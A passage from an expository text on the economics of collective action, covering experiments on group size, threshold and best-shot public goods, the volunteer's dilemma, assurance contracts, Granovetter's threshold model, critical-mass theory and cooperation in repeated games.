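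*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) compared groups of four and ten. Members of the larger groups contributed less when m, each member's return per unit contributed, fell as the group grew. When m stayed the same, there was no statistically significant difference in contributions.

Ten people is still a small group, so Isaac, Walker and Williams ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 (*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, 1994). In each round, every student had 50 tokens, worth one cent each if kept, and m was usually 0.30 or 0.75. Paying large groups in cash was expensive, so in 77 of the experiments students earned up to three extra points on their course grade. These games had ten rounds, and each round lasted several days.

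When m was 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10. When m was 0.75, group size made no clear difference. The groups of 100 contributed around 30 to 40 per cent of their tokens in the later rounds. In the last round, nearly 40 per cent of their members gave nothing, and 15 to 20 per cent gave everything.

Missed rounds may explain part of the difference at the lower return, because the computer recorded a contribution of zero for anyone who missed one. In later rounds, up to 60 per cent of students in groups of four with m at 0.30 missed the deadline, compared with 35 to 45 per cent in groups of 100. But missed rounds can't be the whole explanation. In three games with 40 players, the researchers paid cash and held all ten rounds in one session, and contributions were higher than in the matching games for course credit.

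Isaac and colleagues suggested that people contribute in the hope that others will follow, and that this hope is more reasonable in a large group. When m is 0.30, someone who gives ten tokens loses seven, and breaks even only if the others give about 23 in total. That is almost eight tokens each in a group of four, but only about a quarter of a token each in a group of 100. To test this, they ran games with 40 players and m at 0.03, where the others would need to give more than eight tokens each. Contributions fell sharply over the rounds, as they had in small groups with m at 0.30. The explanation does not account for the finding that raising m from 0.30 to 0.75 made no difference in the large groups.

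They also varied the length of the game, using groups of ten with m at 0.30. In two 40-round games, average contributions fell from 57.5 per cent of tokens to 6.8 per cent. In a 60-round game they fell from 51 to 19.2 per cent. Contributions fell more slowly in longer games, so players seem to have considered how many rounds were left as well as what they had learned from earlier ones. This evidence is thin, because there was only one 60-round game and its players had all played in one of the 40-round games.

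Later results are mixed. *Cooperation in small groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2015) also found that groups of eight cooperated more than groups of four when m was low, but less when m was high. *Conditional cooperation and group size* (Li and Noussair, 2023) lists five studies in which larger groups cooperated more and four with unclear or inconsistent results.

Li and Noussair investigated whether group size changes people's willingness to cooperate or only their expectations of others. They had 66 students play in groups of two, four and eight, with 20 points each and m fixed at 0.7. The students first chose a contribution, then filled in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the rest of the group. They learned nothing about other people's choices until the end.

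The students contributed an average of 4.9 points in pairs, 6.8 in groups of four and 7.2 in groups of eight. Their tables changed much less with group size. In every size of group, between 45 and 48 per cent of the students were conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others do. Two-thirds of the students kept the same general pattern in all three sizes. Those who were always conditional cooperators contributed 0.76 points more in pairs, and 0.80 more in groups of eight, for each extra point in the others' average.

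Li and Noussair concluded that conditional cooperators give more in larger groups because they correctly expect the other members to give more. They inferred these expectations from the students' choices rather than asking about them. The share of students who gave nothing regardless of what the others did fell from 26 per cent in pairs to 17 per cent in groups of eight. That fall was not statistically significant, but with only 66 students the experiment could easily have missed a real change in willingness to cooperate.

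## Goods that need a minimum number of contributors

In the linear public goods game, each contribution adds the same amount to the supply, whatever other people give. Some goods combine contributions differently, and the people who want them may not face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two neighbours can each pay 6 towards a good that is worth 10 to each of them when complete. The table shows what one neighbour earns by paying and by not paying.

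| How payments combine | If the other doesn't pay | If the other pays | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each payment produces half the good | Pay −1, don't pay 0 | Pay 4, don't pay 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The good needs both payments | Pay −6, don't pay 0 | Pay 4, don't pay 0 | Coordination game |
| The good needs only one payment | Pay 4, don't pay 0 | Pay 4, don't pay 10 | Chicken |

Not paying is the dominant strategy only in the first row. In the other two rows, the better choice depends on what the other neighbour does.

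The second row is an example of a weakest-link good, where the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets. A sea wall, for instance, protects an island only as well as its lowest section does. Nobody can free-ride on such a good, because a neighbour who doesn't pay goes without. There are two equilibria, one where both neighbours pay and one where neither does, since anyone who pays alone loses 6. Both neighbours prefer the first, but either may hold back if they doubt the other will pay.

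It is harder to stay confident that everyone else will pay when the group is large. With these payoffs, paying is worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else will pay is at least 60 per cent. If each person pays 95 per cent of the time, that chance is 63 per cent in a group of ten and below 1 per cent in a group of 100. Free-riding can also return if some members can't afford their share, because each richer member may wait for another to cover the shortfall.

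The third row is a best-shot good, where only the largest contribution counts. For example, once one laboratory has found a vaccine, a second discovery of it adds nothing. Each neighbour would like the other to pay, but would rather pay alone than go without. Game theorists call this game chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Each driver wants the other to swerve, but would rather lose face than crash. The game has two equilibria in which neither neighbour chooses at random, and in both, one neighbour pays and the other free-rides.

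A group gets a threshold good only if contributions reach a set minimum. When people can only contribute or refuse, the extreme cases are weakest-link goods, which need everyone to contribute, and best-shot goods, which need only one person. When the minimum is between these extremes, people may hold back because they fear that too few others will contribute, or because they hope that enough others will.

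### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) studied the best-shot game with any number of players. Each of n people can volunteer at a cost of c. If at least one does, everyone receives b, which is larger than c. The group does best with exactly one volunteer, but if its members can't agree on who, each may decide partly at random whether to volunteer.

Let q be the probability that a given person does not volunteer. Someone who volunteers gets b − c for certain. Someone who doesn't gets b unless all the other n − 1 people also hold back, so their expected payoff is b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). People randomise only if both choices are equally good:

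b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹)

This gives qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, so each person volunteers with probability

1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The table gives the results when volunteering costs a fifth of what the good is worth to each person.

| People | Chance that a given person volunteers | Chance that nobody volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 19.7% |

Adding people makes failure more likely, because each person becomes less likely to volunteer, and this outweighs the increase in potential volunteers. If b is 10 and c is 2, the chance of failure approaches 20 per cent as the group grows but never reaches it. Everyone's expected payoff is 8, the same as they would get by volunteering. If the group chose one volunteer by lot, that person would get 8 and all the others 10.

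Diekmann linked the model to what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, 85 per cent of students who thought that they alone could hear someone having a seizure reported it before it ended. Only 31 per cent did so when they thought that four others could hear it too. This fits the model's prediction that each person is less likely to help in a larger group, but does not clearly fit its prediction that a larger group is less likely to produce any helper at all. If five people each had a 31 per cent chance of responding, independently, the chance that at least one would respond would be 84 per cent, about the same as for one person alone.

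The model makes a stranger prediction when people have different costs. Suppose the good is worth 10 to each of two people, and volunteering costs Ann 1 and Bob 5. Ann will randomise only if there is a 10 per cent chance that Bob won't volunteer, and Bob only if there is a 50 per cent chance that Ann won't. So when both randomise in equilibrium, Bob volunteers 90 per cent of the time and Ann, whose cost is lower, only 50 per cent. In later work, Diekmann called this kind of result paradoxical and doubted that people behave that way. It seems more likely that both would expect Ann to volunteer, and her volunteering alone is also an equilibrium.

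### When the good needs several contributors

A year before Diekmann's paper, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, analysed goods that may need more than one contributor. Suppose a good needs contributions from at least five people in a group of ten. If exactly four of the other nine contribute, one person's contribution is pivotal, meaning that the group would not get the good without it. If fewer than four others contribute, that person's money is wasted, and if more than four do, the group would get the good anyway.

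The game has many equilibria. In one, nobody contributes, because a single contribution would achieve nothing. In others, exactly five people contribute, because each of the five is pivotal and the other five have no reason to join them. There are 252 ways to choose the five, all equally efficient, but each person prefers the ones in which they don't contribute.

If nothing singles out five people, everyone may contribute with the same probability. Suppose that probability is one half. There are 126 ways to choose four people out of nine, so the chance that a contribution is pivotal is

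126 × (1/2)⁹ = 126/512 ≈ 0.246

or about 25 per cent. A rational egoist therefore contributes if the good is worth more than about four times the cost. If it is worth exactly 512/126 times the cost, each person is indifferent, so everyone contributing half the time is an equilibrium. The group then gets the good 62 per cent of the time.

With the same costs there is another, unstable equilibrium in which each person contributes about 39 per cent of the time. If people contributed slightly more often, a contribution would be more likely to be pivotal, which would encourage others to contribute until everyone did so half the time. If they contributed slightly less often, contributions would fall to zero.

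Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, proved that if the number of contributors required stays the same, larger groups do worse in the best equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike. In one example, six people must contribute to provide the good, and contributing costs each of them a fifth of what the good is worth to them. A group of seven succeeds about 97 per cent of the time and a group of 22 about 47 per cent. In any larger group nobody contributes, because one person's contribution is never likely enough to be decisive to justify its cost. This supports Olson's claim that larger groups are less likely to get any of the good, but success becomes impossible only when contributing is fairly expensive. If contributing cost a tenth of the benefit, even an enormous group would succeed about 79 per cent of the time, because it would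 average between seven and eight contributors even though each person would hardly ever contribute.

People may also not know how many contributors a good needs. McBride (2003) showed that a little uncertainty about the threshold can increase contributions if the good is valuable enough and reduce them if it isn't. Suppose the minimum was known to be five but is now equally likely to be four, five or six. A sixth contribution used to be useless but now has a one-in-three chance of being pivotal. A fifth used to be certain to matter if four others had contributed, but now it also has only a one-in-three chance. If the good is worth more than three times the cost of contributing, there is an equilibrium with six contributors. If it is worth less, nobody contributes. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* finds that when the good's cost is uncertain, the group often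 gets too little of it in every equilibrium.

### Whether a contribution has to be pivotal

All these calculations assume that a contribution is worth making only if the outcome might depend on it. The political theorist Richard Tuck rejected that assumption in *Free Riding* (2008), arguing that a contribution can help cause an outcome even if others would have brought it about anyway.

Brennan (2009), in *Tuck on the Rationality of Voting*, illustrates the argument with an election that candidate A wins by 10,000 votes to candidate B's 3,999. A needed only 4,000 votes to win. Tuck regards 4,000 of A's votes as producing the victory and the other 6,000 as surplus, so each of A's voters has a 40 per cent chance of having helped to produce it, even though A would have won without that person's vote. For Tuck, a good chance of helping to cause the result gives anyone who wants A to win a reason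 to vote, even if they feel no duty to do so.

Many collective efforts, such as paying union dues, have no clear threshold. Tuck compared Olson's reasoning about them to the ancient paradox of the heap. Adding one stone never seems to turn a few stones into a heap, but somebody who keeps adding stones eventually has one. A person building a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path, lays the next stone even though it seems too small to matter. Amadae explains in *Richard Tuck, Free Riding* that Tuck wanted people to treat such efforts as if they had a threshold, and to contribute until they judged that there was enough.

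Tuck also thought that many supposed prisoner's dilemmas are really games of chicken, because people would rather contribute than see a valued institution collapse. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone may have no reason to help pay for a police force that millions of others support, but if there were no police, joining a local patrol might be worth the effort.

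Brennan replies that even if Tuck is right about causes, he has not shown that voting is rational. Given how everyone else votes, A wins whether a particular supporter votes or stays at home. If that supporter also wants to watch television, staying at home achieves both aims and voting achieves only one. Tuck's argument works better for people who value having helped to cause the victory. But somebody who values that at $50, and has a 40 per cent chance of it, expects only $20 of satisfaction from voting. If an evening of films is worth $40 to them, they should still stay at home.

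The reply succeeds against Tuck's general claim, because a rational egoist compares what would happen under each choice, and an unneeded contribution changes only the contributor's costs. Tuck's argument is stronger for small groups, where a contribution may well be pivotal. Amadae mainly criticises Tuck for never directly addressing Hardin's version of the problem. In the five-person prisoner's dilemma, every contribution changes the outcome but still costs the contributor more than it returns.

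### Refunds and assurance contracts

If people get their money back when the group misses the threshold, they no longer risk wasting a contribution, but they can still hope that others will pay instead. In the ten-person example, refunds raise the probability that each person contributes from 50 to about 56 per cent, and the group's chance of success from 62 to 75 per cent. Palfrey and Rosenthal proved that each equilibrium of this random kind has a counterpart with refunds in which the expected number of contributors is higher. However, refunds don't remove the equilibria in which the group fails. It is still an equilibrium for only three of the ten to contribute and get their money back, because no one person can bring the number up to five.

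Crowdfunding campaigns often use this rule, which economists call an assurance contract: the organiser collects the pledges only if they reach a target. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed that the organiser also pay a bonus to everyone who pledged if the campaign fails. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* gives the example of a village road that needs a payment of $9 from every villager. The road is worth $15 to each, and pledging costs $1 in time and trouble. With a $2 bonus, a villager who pledges gains $5 if the road goes ahead and $1 if it doesn't, while one who refuses gets nothing. Pledging is therefore the dominant strategy, and if everyone pledges, the organiser never pays a bonus. The example depends on the road needing every villager's payment. If it could go ahead without some of them, each villager might still hope to get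 the road without paying.

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested refund bonuses in groups of ten. Each project cost 300 experimental dollars and was worth between 20 and 100 to each player, who knew only their own value. Players had two minutes to make pledges and could see the running total. A 20 per cent bonus on pledges made in the first minute raised the success rate by more than half, compared with refunds alone. Bonuses on all pledges worked about as well but cost more, partly because a rush of last-moment pledges sometimes fell short of the target.

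Ordinary refunds have done less in experiments. Alberti, Cartwright and Cartwright (2021), in *Predicting Efficiency in Threshold Public Good Games*, report that groups usually reach the threshold only 30 to 70 per cent of the time when players can choose how much to give. They attribute this to players adjusting towards whatever would have been best in the previous round. For example, if five players overshoot the threshold by 10, each sees that they could have given less. But if all five then give 3 less, the group falls short by 5. Using a model of this kind, they predict that refunds help only when players have very little money to contribute. Otherwise the main difficulty is deciding who gives how much, which a refund doesn't settle.

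Refunds also had a small effect in other experiments. Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010), in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, had people play a public goods game once, with various thresholds and refund rates. Thresholds imposed by the experimenters at best had no effect and often made matters worse, because players failed to coordinate. Jacobson and Spraggon (2025), in *No Refund, No Problem*, used a good that gave a return on every contribution and a higher return above a threshold. Automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly, but almost all groups reached the threshold, so refunds could prevent few failures.

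### Private protection in 34 countries

People can sometimes protect themselves instead of contributing to a shared solution. For example, a rich country can build flood defences whether or not the world limits global warming. *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice among 7,504 university students.

Participants played in groups of four, with two "rich" players who started with 120 units of money and two "poor" players who started with 80. Over ten rounds, each player could spend up to 20 units a round on private protection, which cost 60 and covered only the buyer, or on a shared solution, which cost 160 and covered all four. Players without either kind of protection at the end lost all their remaining money.

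The shared solution was cheaper for the group. If all four players relied on it, they would keep 240 units between them, compared with 160 if each bought private protection. But no player could afford the shared solution alone, so anyone who doubted that the others would contribute had good reason to buy private protection.

Groups kept about 86 units on average, and only 15 of the 1,876 groups kept the full 240. Although 61 per cent of groups paid for the shared solution, in four-fifths of those groups at least one player had also bought private protection, so the group paid twice. Some other groups left some members without protection.

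In every country, rich players bought private protection more often than poor ones (62 per cent against 32 per cent overall). They gave 31 per cent of their money to the shared solution, while poor players gave 40 per cent. This differs from Olson's "exploitation" of the great by the small, probably because the rich players could more easily afford an alternative. About 16 per cent of poor players ended up unprotected, compared with 6 per cent of rich ones. It made no detectable difference whether players had become rich by luck or by doing well in an arithmetic task.

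Groups were more likely to fund the shared solution if they gave more in the first round or included more conditional cooperators. These are correlations, and groups that gave more early on may have been more cooperative in other ways. Every group could buy private protection, so the experiment can't show how many more groups would have funded the shared solution without that option. Malthouse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in the Netherlands which found that private options weaken support for shared ones.

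## How early contributors draw in others

In the threshold games of the previous section, everyone chose at the same time and had to guess what the others would do. But people can often see what others do before deciding. A worker may wait to see how many colleagues have walked out before joining a strike. An early contribution then adds to the good and changes the choice facing those who have yet to decide.

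### Thresholds for joining in

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. This is different from the threshold in a threshold public good, which is the minimum contribution needed to provide the good. The paper's main example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as more people join, but it also mentions strikes, voting, the spread of birth control and walking out of a dull lecture.

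Suppose 100 people are in a square, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else joins.

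The two crowds' average thresholds differ by a hundredth of a point. Granovetter imagined newspapers blaming the large riot on a crowd of radicals and the small one on a lone troublemaker among solid citizens. He concluded that what a group does is a poor guide to what its members want. The sociologists Macy and Evtushenko wrote that he shifted attention from the average level of interest in acting "to its distribution".

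The general rule is short. Let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. If a share r has acted so far, the share that will have acted after the next step is F(r), and the process stops when

F(r) = r

In the altered crowd it stops at 1 per cent, because only 1 per cent of people have a threshold of 1 per cent or less.

Granovetter found a similar jump when thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. About four people in 100 riot when the standard deviation is 12, but practically everyone does when it is 13. He saw no obvious sociological reason for the jump, but Oliver reworked the example and offered one. As the spread widens, more people are willing to act alone, and at some point there are enough of them to set off people with slightly higher thresholds. She put the share of people who would act alone at nearly 5 per cent of the crowd when the jump occurs.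 The correct figure is about 2 per cent, so people with thresholds just above zero also matter, but her explanation still works.

Chance can also make similar groups behave differently. If a city's residents have thresholds running evenly from 0 to 99 per cent, and crowds of 100 form at random, about 37 per cent of the crowds will contain nobody willing to start a riot. In about half of the crowds, no more than one person will riot. Granovetter suggested that this could help explain why cities with larger Black populations had more riots in the 1960s. If each tense gathering has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a large riot, a city with one gathering has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a large riot, but a city with ten has only a 35 per cent chance, even if its residents are no readier to riot.

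Friendships can change the result too. Suppose someone with a threshold of 50 per cent is in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 have joined. If this person knows 20 of the 100, 15 of whom have joined, and gives friends twice the weight of strangers, the weighted share of rioters is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and the person joins. In computer simulations, friendships usually kept the riot of 100 from growing beyond a single person, while the altered crowd rarely produced more than five to ten rioters. The large riot grows only if each person who joins triggers the next, so almost any disturbance can stop it.

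### What the threshold model leaves out

Granovetter assumed that people act rationally, that they can see how many others have acted, and that their thresholds stay the same as events unfold. A threshold shows only what someone will do, not whether they like the result. Most of the delinquent boys whom the sociologist David Matza interviewed did not particularly want to break the law, but each went along because he would have lost status by refusing.

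The model also requires that once enough people have joined to make joining worthwhile for someone, a larger number never makes it unattractive again. Granovetter gives the example of a diner who breaks this rule by avoiding both empty and packed restaurants. A free rider who would help to start a project but stops contributing once others have contributed enough also breaks it. The model is therefore a better fit for activities that become safer as more people join than for goods where other people's contributions make one's own unnecessary.

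Thresholds are hard to measure before people act. In a test that Granovetter describes, David Dozier used records from 18 Korean villages to estimate how women's thresholds for adopting family planning varied with their characteristics. He then predicted adoption in five other villages. The threshold model did better than standard methods only when those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds. Dozier could not have measured some of these characteristics before adoption began, so they may partly result from adoption.

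### Falling and rising returns

Critical-mass theory deals with whether one contribution makes the next more or less worthwhile. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, based it on the production function, which relates the total contributed to how much of the good the group gets. Returns fall if each contribution adds less than the one before, as with calls to report a pothole, where the first few may be enough to get it repaired. Returns rise if each contribution adds more, as in a strike, where the first few strikers usually achieve little.

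The critical mass is a small number of people who behave differently from typical members. When returns fall, they tend to provide some of the good while the others do nothing. When returns rise, their initial contributions can make it worthwhile for the others to join.

Early gifts can discourage later ones. Suppose Maya and Tom can each pay $10 towards a good. The first payment produces ten units and the second produces five. Each unit is worth $3 to Maya and $1.50 to Tom. If Maya pays first, Tom gives nothing, because a second payment would bring him only $7.50. If Tom pays first, he gets $15 for his $10, and Maya then pays too, because five more units are worth $15 to her. The general result, from an abstract on the University of Wisconsin's *Research* page, is that when returns fall, contributions can be highest if the least interested people go first.

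Maya therefore has a reason to hide her enthusiasm. Tom also has a reason to wait, if he looks ahead. Paying first would leave him $12.50 better off, but if he waits, Maya will pay for ten units, which are worth $15 to him and cost him nothing. So the favourable order may never occur among people who can predict each other's choices.

With rising returns, the problem is getting the first people to contribute. Suppose ten people can each give $9. The first contribution adds $2 to every member's benefit, the second adds $4, the third $6, and so on. Each of the first four contributors pays more than their own contribution brings them. The fifth gets $10 for $9 and later ones get more, so after four people have contributed, none of the remaining members gains by free-riding.

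If one member is rich enough to make the first four contributions alone, she pays $36 for an immediate return of $20. The other nine then find it worthwhile to give, which raises each person's benefit to $182. In a group without such a member, anyone sure that the other nine would follow would still gladly go first, because ten contributions bring each person $110. People hold back because they doubt that the others will give. A binding agreement removes that doubt, and Oliver and her colleagues thought contracts most suitable when each contribution adds more than the one before.

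Centola (2013) points out that this does not explain where the critical mass itself comes from. Marwell and Oliver answer that large differences in resources will produce some highly motivated people who can afford to begin. But money is not enough, because the rich member in the example loses $16 if nobody follows her. She must also either expect the others to respond or value the good more than they do.

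Michael Macy, whose models Oliver reviews, showed how a group can start contributing without anyone looking ahead. In his model, people repeat actions that have worked out well and abandon those that have not. If going without the shared good is bad enough, they keep experimenting until enough of them happen to contribute at the same time. The group then settles into permanent contributors and permanent free riders. Both are better off than before, and the contributors gain enough to keep contributing.

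### Choosing whom to recruit

Marwell, Oliver and a colleague simulated groups in which an organiser tries to sign members up to an all-or-nothing agreement to fund a good with rising returns. According to Oliver, greater differences in members' resources or interest in the good helped groups whose average member would have given too little, but hurt those whose average member would have given enough.

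Social ties helped by letting the organiser reach more people. In unequal groups, concentrating the ties in a few people also helped, because the organiser was then more likely to know the few members who could give a lot.

An organiser with limited time also has to choose between approaching many people and finding out which ones are worth approaching. Suppose she can either ask 20 people at random from a group of 100, or research the whole group and ask only the best ten. If everyone would give $5, research halves her total from $100 to $50. If ten people would give $32 and the other 90 would give $2, the average is still $5, but research now raises her expected total from $100 to $320. Oliver and Marwell likewise found that information is worth more in more unequal groups.

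Some evidence suggests that being asked matters. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, Walsh and Warland questioned people who had an opinion about restarting its reactor but had not joined a group contesting the issue. Oliver reports that few said they were leaving the work to others. Most criticised the organisations, said they lacked time or said nobody had asked them. Some may have been unwilling to admit to free-riding, but a model in which everyone knows about the campaign and weighs only the burden of joining would leave out people whom no organiser had approached.

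### How much depends on the details

Critical-mass models usually assume that people can compare costs and benefits on one scale and know how much of the good each contribution will produce. Models that use contracts also assume that people keep to them. Oliver warns in her review against drawing general laws from such models. Many theorists chose particular numbers without checking whether other numbers would give the same result, and she includes the numerical examples in her own 1985 paper in this criticism.

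Douglas Heckathorn concluded from a model that very small groups are best at making their members comply with rules. Oliver reproduced his results, but found that the best group size rises when members run little risk of being caught imposing penalties on each other. Heckathorn would have reached a different conclusion about size if he had tested a wider range of assumptions.

Some patterns did recur in models built on very different assumptions. Participation tended to jump once it passed a certain level, and groups tended to divide into people who contributed and people who didn't. Differences between members always affected the outcome, sometimes encouraging collective action and sometimes preventing it.

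### An experiment in 134 Honduran villages

Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, looked for such a jump among 2,591 people in rural Honduras. They randomly assigned villagers to groups of five, which stayed together for ten rounds of the linear public goods game. In each round, every player received 12 lempiras and chose how much to contribute. The researchers doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the five players, so m was 0.4.

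Players earned between about 98 and 290 lempiras in total, in a region where a typical cash income is about 50 lempiras a day. They knew the others came from their village, but not who they were or how many rounds there would be. After each round they saw their group's result. The return on a contribution was always the same, so any jump in contributions would have to come from conditional cooperators responding to each other, not from rising returns.

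Average contributions fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6. The number of players giving nothing rose from 165 to 224, while the number giving everything hardly changed. Papamichalis and colleagues concluded that players divide early into a high path and a low path of contributions and rarely switch. Of the 1,527 players who began above the first-round average, 31 per cent ended below it, while only 18 per cent of the 1,064 who began below it ended above it. Players' choices in the first three rounds also predicted fairly well where they would finish.

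The paths are less separate than this suggests. The researchers report that 53 per cent of players crossed the 6-lempira line at least once, and that about 19 per cent switched sides from one round to the next. They also describe 5.75 lempiras as a tipping point, but players who gave less than that tended to give more in the next round, and those who gave more tended to give less. At a true tipping point, contributions would move away from that amount in both directions.

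Papamichalis and colleagues also estimated that a village had an even chance of finishing with high contributions if about 60 per cent of its players gave more than 5.75 lempiras in the first round. They interpret this share as a critical mass. However, each village had several groups, and players saw only their own group's results, so they could not have been reacting to the village's total. The general decline in contributions could also produce a figure near 60 per cent. Across all villages, 59 per cent of players gave at least 6 lempiras in the first round and 48 per cent did in the last. If a village finishes high when more than half of its players do, a village where this share fell by the average amount would need to start at around 60 per cent.

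The researchers' main estimate of peer influence is that when the other four players gave an average of one lempira more, a player gave about one lempira more in the next round. Their other methods gave different answers:

| Method | Extra lempiras given for each extra lempira in the others' previous average |
|---|---|
| Use what the others gave two rounds earlier to predict what they gave last round | 1.01 |
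| Compare each player's own choices across rounds, allowing for changes in the village | 0.75 |
| Compare all players, allowing for their personal characteristics | About 0 |
| Use the random make-up of groups and trends in other villages | Between −0.14 and 0.90 (95 per cent interval) |

Papamichalis and colleagues prefer the first estimate and treat the near-zero one as descriptive. But the first method works only if the others' earlier contributions affect a player solely through what the others gave last round. This may not hold, because players had seen the earlier results and could still be reacting to them, and the others might have been responding to that player's own earlier contributions. Random assignment avoids much of this problem, but its estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be large or zero.

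Another of their calculations makes one-for-one matching hard to believe. Lasting differences between players account for 62 per cent of the variation in contributions, differences between villages for 3 per cent, and differences between groups for none. If players nearly matched what their group had just given, members of the same group would become more alike and groups would differ more from one another. The experiment provides much better evidence that people differ consistently in how much they give than that early givers raise their groups' contributions.

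The researchers recommend encouraging well-connected villagers to contribute early. Players with more friends gave slightly more, about 0.03 lempiras per friend, but nobody in the game could tell whether a contribution came from a popular neighbour. Testing the recommendation would require choosing at random which groups got a generous, well-connected first contributor, and letting the other players see who it was.

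## Cooperation between self-interested people who meet repeatedly

Players in the Honduran experiment met the same four people ten times. The prospect of further rounds can make rational egoists contribute, depending on what they know about when the game will end.

### When everyone knows the last round

In the example of the linear public goods game, four players have 20 tokens each and m = 0.4. Suppose they all know the game will last ten rounds. A contribution in round ten can't influence anything later, so rational egoists give nothing. In round nine they know that nobody will contribute in round ten whatever they do now, so they give nothing then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. It predicts zero contributions in every round, however long the game lasts, but people in experiments usually contribute a good deal in the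 early rounds.

### When there may always be another round

Now suppose that each round may be followed by another. Let δ be the weight a player puts on the next round's earnings relative to this round's. If the game has a 75 per cent chance of continuing after each round, δ is 0.75 for a player who values later earnings as much as current ones, and lower for an impatient player.

If all four players follow a "grim trigger" strategy, they contribute everything until somebody gives less, and contribute nothing from then on. While cooperation lasts, each earns 32 a round. A player who defects by keeping all 20 tokens earns 44 once and 20 in every later round. Defecting therefore gains 12 now and loses 12 in each later round. The later rounds have a combined weight of δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). Contributing is at least as good as defecting if this weight is at least 1, that is,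 if δ is at least 0.5.

In general, a defector gains 1 − m for each token kept and loses mn − 1 per token in each later round. Contributing is worthwhile if

1 − m ≤ (mn − 1) × δ/(1 − δ)

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (1 − m)/((n − 1)m)

The threat is believable in one sense, because once everyone else has stopped contributing, each player does best to stop too. The table shows the smallest δ that makes cooperation possible.

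| People | m fixed at 0.4 | Total return (m × n) fixed at 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.62 |

When m is fixed, a defector's later loss grows with each new member. When the total return is fixed, the later loss stays the same, but a defector in a larger group gains slightly more because less of their contribution would have come back to them. The minimum never rises above 0.625. On this calculation, a large group can cooperate, but only if everybody notices a single defection and reacts to it. Olson thought this would not happen in a latent group.

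### The folk theorem and the need for a state

The folk theorem, which game theorists knew informally before anyone published it, generalises this result. If players care enough about the future, every outcome that gives each player more, on average, than the least the others could hold them to can arise in an equilibrium of the repeated game. In the four-player example, the others can't hold anyone below 20, since a player can always keep their tokens. The theorem therefore covers full contributions, but also everyone giving one token and earning 20.6, or three people giving everything and earning 24 each while the fourth gives nothing and earns 44.

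Earlier versions of the folk theorem relied on threats that players might not want to carry out, assumed that people don't discount the future at all, or covered fewer outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, removed these limits for two players and, under one condition, for larger groups. In their proof for larger groups, the others punish a defector for long enough to wipe out the gain, then receive a small reward. Anyone who shirks the punishment becomes the next target. The condition is that the group can reward the punishers without also rewarding the target. The theorem fails in a three-player game where everyone always receives the same payoff.

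In *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976), the political theorist Michael Taylor used repeated games to challenge the case for the state. Thomas Hobbes had argued that people need a state to make them keep the peace, and later writers justified state provision of public goods in a similar way. Taylor replied that such arguments rest on a prisoner's dilemma played only once. People who deal with each other indefinitely may cooperate without compulsion, each on condition that enough others do. He also argued that states weaken the communities in which such cooperation develops.

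Taylor's argument shows that the prisoner's dilemma alone does not prove that a state is necessary. It leaves open whether millions of strangers could do without one, and Taylor expected cooperation to be harder in large groups, whose members can't easily watch each other.

İriş (2025), in *Minimum Contribution Requirement in an Infinitely Repeated Public Goods Game*, found that a compulsory minimum contribution can hinder long-term cooperation. The minimum makes a breakdown of cooperation less harmful, so the threat of a breakdown deters defection less. But it also limits how much a defector can gain by withholding contributions, and in the linear game the two effects cancel out. In the four-player example, a compulsory contribution of 10 tokens would halve the gain from defecting and the loss in each later round, both from 12 to 6.

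### Doubt about other players' motives

Backward induction requires every player to be certain that the others are rational egoists. In 1982 David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a little doubt about this can sustain cooperation for most of a game with a known end. In their model, there is a small chance that a player follows "tit for tat", cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. An egoist then has a reason to imitate such a player until near the end.

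A simpler version, based on a proof by Fudenberg and Maskin, uses the grim trigger. Suppose two people can each contribute 10 tokens, and m is 0.8. Each earns 16 if both contribute and 10 if neither does. If only one contributes, the contributor earns 8 and the other earns 18. Both are egoists, but each thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other is committed to the grim trigger.

With T rounds left, someone who defects earns 18 now and 10 in each later round, or 10T + 8 in total. Someone who keeps contributing until the other defects earns 16T if the other is committed. At worst, an egoistic partner defects at once, and the contributor gets 8 now and 10 in each later round, or 10T − 2. Contributing is better even on this pessimistic assumption if

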